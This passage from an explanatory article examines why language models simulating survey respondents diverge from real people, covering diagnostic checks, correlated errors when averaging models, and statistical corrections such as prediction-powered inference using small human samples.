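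Manning and Horton then drew 1,500 games at random from the 883,320 they had designed, and had 4,500 people play them. On average, the mixture gave people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as the ordinary model did. At least part of the original failure therefore came from how researchers asked for answers, though finding the right mixture required human data.

Larger models may now fail in the opposite way. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that models reason more deeply as they get larger and that, past some size, they move away from how people play and toward the Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing only their own choice. The games differed from those used with GPT-4, so the results aren't directly comparable, but greater ability doesn't guarantee more humanlike answers.

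Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) studied how repetition and hallucination are related in *From Loops to Oops*. They asked models for lists of 25 items when at most 15 correct answers existed. When small models ran out of facts, they mostly repeated items already on the list. Larger models and models with more pretraining or instruction tuning invented new ones. Within a single reply, models tended to start with correct answers, move on to invented ones and end by repeating themselves.

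Ivgi and colleagues found that a higher temperature made a model repeat its own output less, but also produced more false items and fewer correct ones. They also looked for passages recited from the training data and found none. Someone who raises the temperature to get more varied answers in a simulated survey may therefore get variety that doesn't come from real people.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and they kept inventing items even after the researchers showed them examples of declining to answer. Newer models differ more from one another. In the recall test in *Plausible but Not Valid*, the models that replied that they didn't know were mostly OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude models, while several Gemini and open models invented questions.

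### Five checks

A researcher can't identify the causes from a single result. In the illustration, A ended up with 35% after preference training, a low temperature and some recitation. A model with a reward gap of 1.15β, sampled at temperature 1 and with nothing memorised, would also give A 35%. To tell the two models apart, the researcher has to change a condition such as the temperature. At temperature 1, the first model would give A 44%, while the second would still give it 35%.

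A researcher can start by checking the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options, if the developer makes them available. If these match the population but the replies don't, the mismatch comes from the sampling settings, not the training. The main confounder is the model's bias toward certain option positions or labels, which shuffling the options helps to reveal. The first token's probabilities may also not match the answer the model gives in a full sentence.

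If the probabilities aren't available, a researcher can ask each persona how likely it is to choose each option. Doudkin compared this with having personas tick every option that applied. In two of five models, no persona ticked that they had visited an emergency room, although 22.1% of Americans in the survey had. Across the three surveys in his main analysis, no persona ticked the option in 66 of the 128 combinations of model and option, but every option received some probability when personas were asked how likely they were to choose it.

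Stated probabilities can also be too high. On a German question that allowed at most two choices, the probabilities from two models added up to 620% and 760%, compared with 192% for people's choices. They were more accurate than the ticked answers only after Doudkin scaled them down.

Comparing a base model with its post-trained version isolates the effect of post-training. In the illustration, it would show that the base model had the right shares, but not whether the later error came from example answers or from preference training. To tell those two apart, a researcher needs copies of the model from each stage. Differences between the prompts can confound the comparison, because a base model has to continue a text while a chat model follows an instruction. *Emulate or Estimate?* gave the base model an interview transcript and told the chat model to play a participant. Researchers also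 can't make this comparison for the strongest models, because the developers don't release the base versions.

Rewording a question tests whether the answer depends on particular text. If answer A falls from 35% to 27% after a rewording that keeps the meaning, the model was probably reciting something, though the new wording may also draw on different writers in the training data, and people's answers can change with wording too. To interpret the drop, a researcher needs to know how much the rewording would change people's answers and how much the model's answers vary when the same question is repeated.

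*Plausible but Not Valid* measured the second of these. Translating its questionnaire from Lithuanian to English shifted the models' average answers by 0.26 points, compared with 0.05 points between two runs in the same language. No people answered both versions, so people might show some of the same shift. GPT-4's change in the money game is harder to justify, because the rules were the same in both languages. It asked for 19 in English but almost always for 20 in Chinese.

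A model's answers can also change over time. When Gao and colleagues repeated their experiment six months later, Claude 3 Sonnet had gone from almost always choosing 20 to almost always choosing 19. A researcher who had reworded the question in between, without rerunning the original version, would have attributed the change to the new wording.

Researchers can use unpublished or later results to test whether a model remembers a survey's findings. If it does well on published polls and badly on comparable new ones, memory is the likely reason. But the two sets of polls that Bang and colleagues used came from different mixes of countries, which makes them harder to compare. New questions may also be harder for reasons unrelated to memory.

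Drawing test questions at random from a defined set, as Manning and Horton did with their games, avoids some of these problems. Hullman and colleagues explain that the estimated accuracy then applies to the whole set, even if the model has memorised some of its members, but not to questions outside it. Few studies take such care. In a review that Hullman and colleagues cite, only one of 53 studies compared models' predictions for new scenarios with people's predictions for the same scenarios.

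Finally, a researcher can compare a model's individual replies with its description of the population. If the description is accurate and the replies aren't, the model has information about the population but fails to reproduce it when it answers as individuals. The description can also score better than the replies just because the model remembers the poll results or guesses cautiously, so this check works best on new polls, with an even split as a baseline.

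Together, these checks can separate the effects of sampling settings from those of training, post-training from pretraining, and memory from inference. Separating the causes within post-training is much harder from outside the company. A reward that favours B and a set of example answers that favours B can produce the same probabilities, and outsiders can't tell which one did so by questioning the finished model.

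### Why more models may not help

Averaging several models reduces errors that the models don't share. Suppose that M models have errors of equal size and that any two of them have errors with a correlation of ρ. The squared error of their average, as a fraction of one model's, is

(1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M

With ρ = 0.8, sixteen models still leave 0.81 of the squared error, and adding more cannot bring it below 0.8. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a similar result for answers that are either right or wrong: adding models with correlated errors does not necessarily reduce the chance of a mistake to zero.

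In practice, different models' errors are highly correlated. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.83 between two models' errors on estimation questions. Questions with extremely large or small answers inflated this figure, and more robust measures gave 0.60 to 0.69. Repeated answers from the same model varied independently around that model's average, so averaging them reduces random variation but leaves the shared error.

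*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between accurate models and between models from the same developer. Choosing only the most accurate models may therefore mean choosing models that make the same mistakes.

Shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

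Models also share errors when they estimate survey results. The sixteen models that Bang and colleagues tested were together worth 25 respondents, but would have been worth 207 if their errors had been unrelated. Combining two models typically improved on the stronger one by 2.7%, hardly more than the gain from running the same model twice.

Averaging different models' answers for each simulated employee distorts the results further. If one model answers 1 for an employee and another answers 5, the average is 3. Doing this for every employee pulls the answers towards the middle of the scale and makes the employees more alike.

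*Plausible but Not Valid* averaged the answers of 37 models in August 2026 and scored the result from 0 to 1, based on the distribution of answers and several relationships between them. The averaged answers scored 0.560, lower than any single model's (0.586 to 0.814). The real answers of the same 100 people scored 0.886. The paper suggests that averaging kept the errors the models shared and removed the differences between respondents.

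Much of the averaged answers' low score came from getting zero on one component, worth a fifth of the total, which measures how strongly attitudes to change affect performance through engagement at work. A score of 0.75 on that component would have raised their total to 0.71, the same as the median model's. The result is therefore good evidence that averaging doesn't help, but weaker evidence that it always does worse than any single model.

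A researcher using several models could instead pick one at random for each simulated person. This would preserve the variation between respondents, but it wouldn't remove the errors the models share.

### Correcting an estimate with a few real answers

A researcher doesn't need to know why a model is wrong to correct its estimate. Hullman and colleagues describe methods that compare the model's answers with real ones for a small group of people, then use the difference to adjust the total. One of them, prediction-powered inference, estimates an average as

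H − λ (M₁ − M₂)

H is the average answer of the people in the small sample, M₁ is the average of the model's answers for those same people, and M₂ is the average of its answers for a much larger group from the same population. λ sets how much weight the model's answers get. At λ = 0, the estimate uses only the human answers.

In the same illustration, suppose a researcher surveys 200 people and 28% choose B. The model, given the same 200 profiles, chooses B for 62% of them, and for 65% of another 10,000 profiles. It greatly overestimates support for B, but its lower figure for the 200 people suggests that they are slightly less likely to choose B than the population is. With λ = 1, the estimate is 28 − (62 − 65) = 31%, close to the true 30%.

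However, λ = 1 is a poor choice if the model predicts individuals badly. Suppose the correlation between the model's answers and people's is 0.35. The table shows how many real respondents would give an equally precise estimate.

| Estimate | Support for B | Equivalent number of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 65% | fewer than 2 |
| The 200 people alone | 28% | 200 |
| Corrected, λ = 1 | 31% | about 140 |
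| Corrected, λ = 0.32 | 29% | about 227 |

With λ = 1, the estimate happens to be close to the true value here, but over many samples it would be less precise than an estimate that ignores the model, because it adds the noise in the model's individual answers. The best λ for this correlation is about 0.32, which makes the estimate from 200 people as precise as one from about 227 people without the model.

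With a very large number of synthetic answers and the best λ, a sample of n people has an effective size of n / (1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the model's answers and people's. The gain is therefore small unless the model predicts individuals well. It is 14% at r = 0.35, and doubling the effective sample size would take a correlation of 0.71.

The gains so far have been about this small. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of moral dilemmas in which 10,000 human decisions combined with 100,000 model answers were worth at most 11,275 human decisions alone. In another study, with 100 human answers per survey, the gain was at most 14%. They also point out that a sample large enough to measure a model's error reliably may be large enough to answer the question without the model.

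The correction assumes that the people in the small sample come from the same population as the larger set of profiles, or that the researcher has weighted them to match it. It also assumes that the model did not train on their answers. Although the method is unbiased over many large samples, any one small sample can still be misleading.

Bang and colleagues propose a simpler method that doesn't need a model answer for each person. It treats the model's estimate as if it came from extra respondents and takes a weighted average:

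(n × people's result + w × model's estimate) / (n + w)

The best weight, w, is the number of respondents that the model is worth on similar questions. If the model is worth 23 respondents, adding it to a sample of 20 makes the sample worth 43 on average, while adding it to a sample of 1,000 makes the sample worth only 1,023. Any weight up to twice the best one is better than leaving the model out, so the weight doesn't have to be exact.

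This works on average over many questions, but it can be far off on a single question. If the true share choosing B is 30%, a sample of 20 people also gives 30%, and the model estimates 65%, the combined estimate is 49%. That is 19 points too high, whereas a sample of 20 people alone would typically be off by about 10. Prediction-powered inference works better with a model this biased because it subtracts the bias instead of averaging it in.

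Both methods correct one number at a time. Correcting the national result doesn't correct the result for farmers, because the model may get their answers wrong by a different amount. Doudkin tested whether real results from some groups could correct a model's estimates for others. He used 30 demographic groups from an American survey. For each answer option, he measured the model's average error in the groups with known results and subtracted it from the model's estimates for the remaining groups.

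With ten known groups, the average error of Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 6.1 to 4.4 percentage points, slightly below the 4.9 points from using the national result for every group. The error of Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 5.1 to 3.5 points with one known group. Doudkin designed this test after seeing earlier results and did not compare the method with the statistical models that survey researchers normally use to estimate opinion in small groups. Those models could use the same ten results without synthetic respondents.
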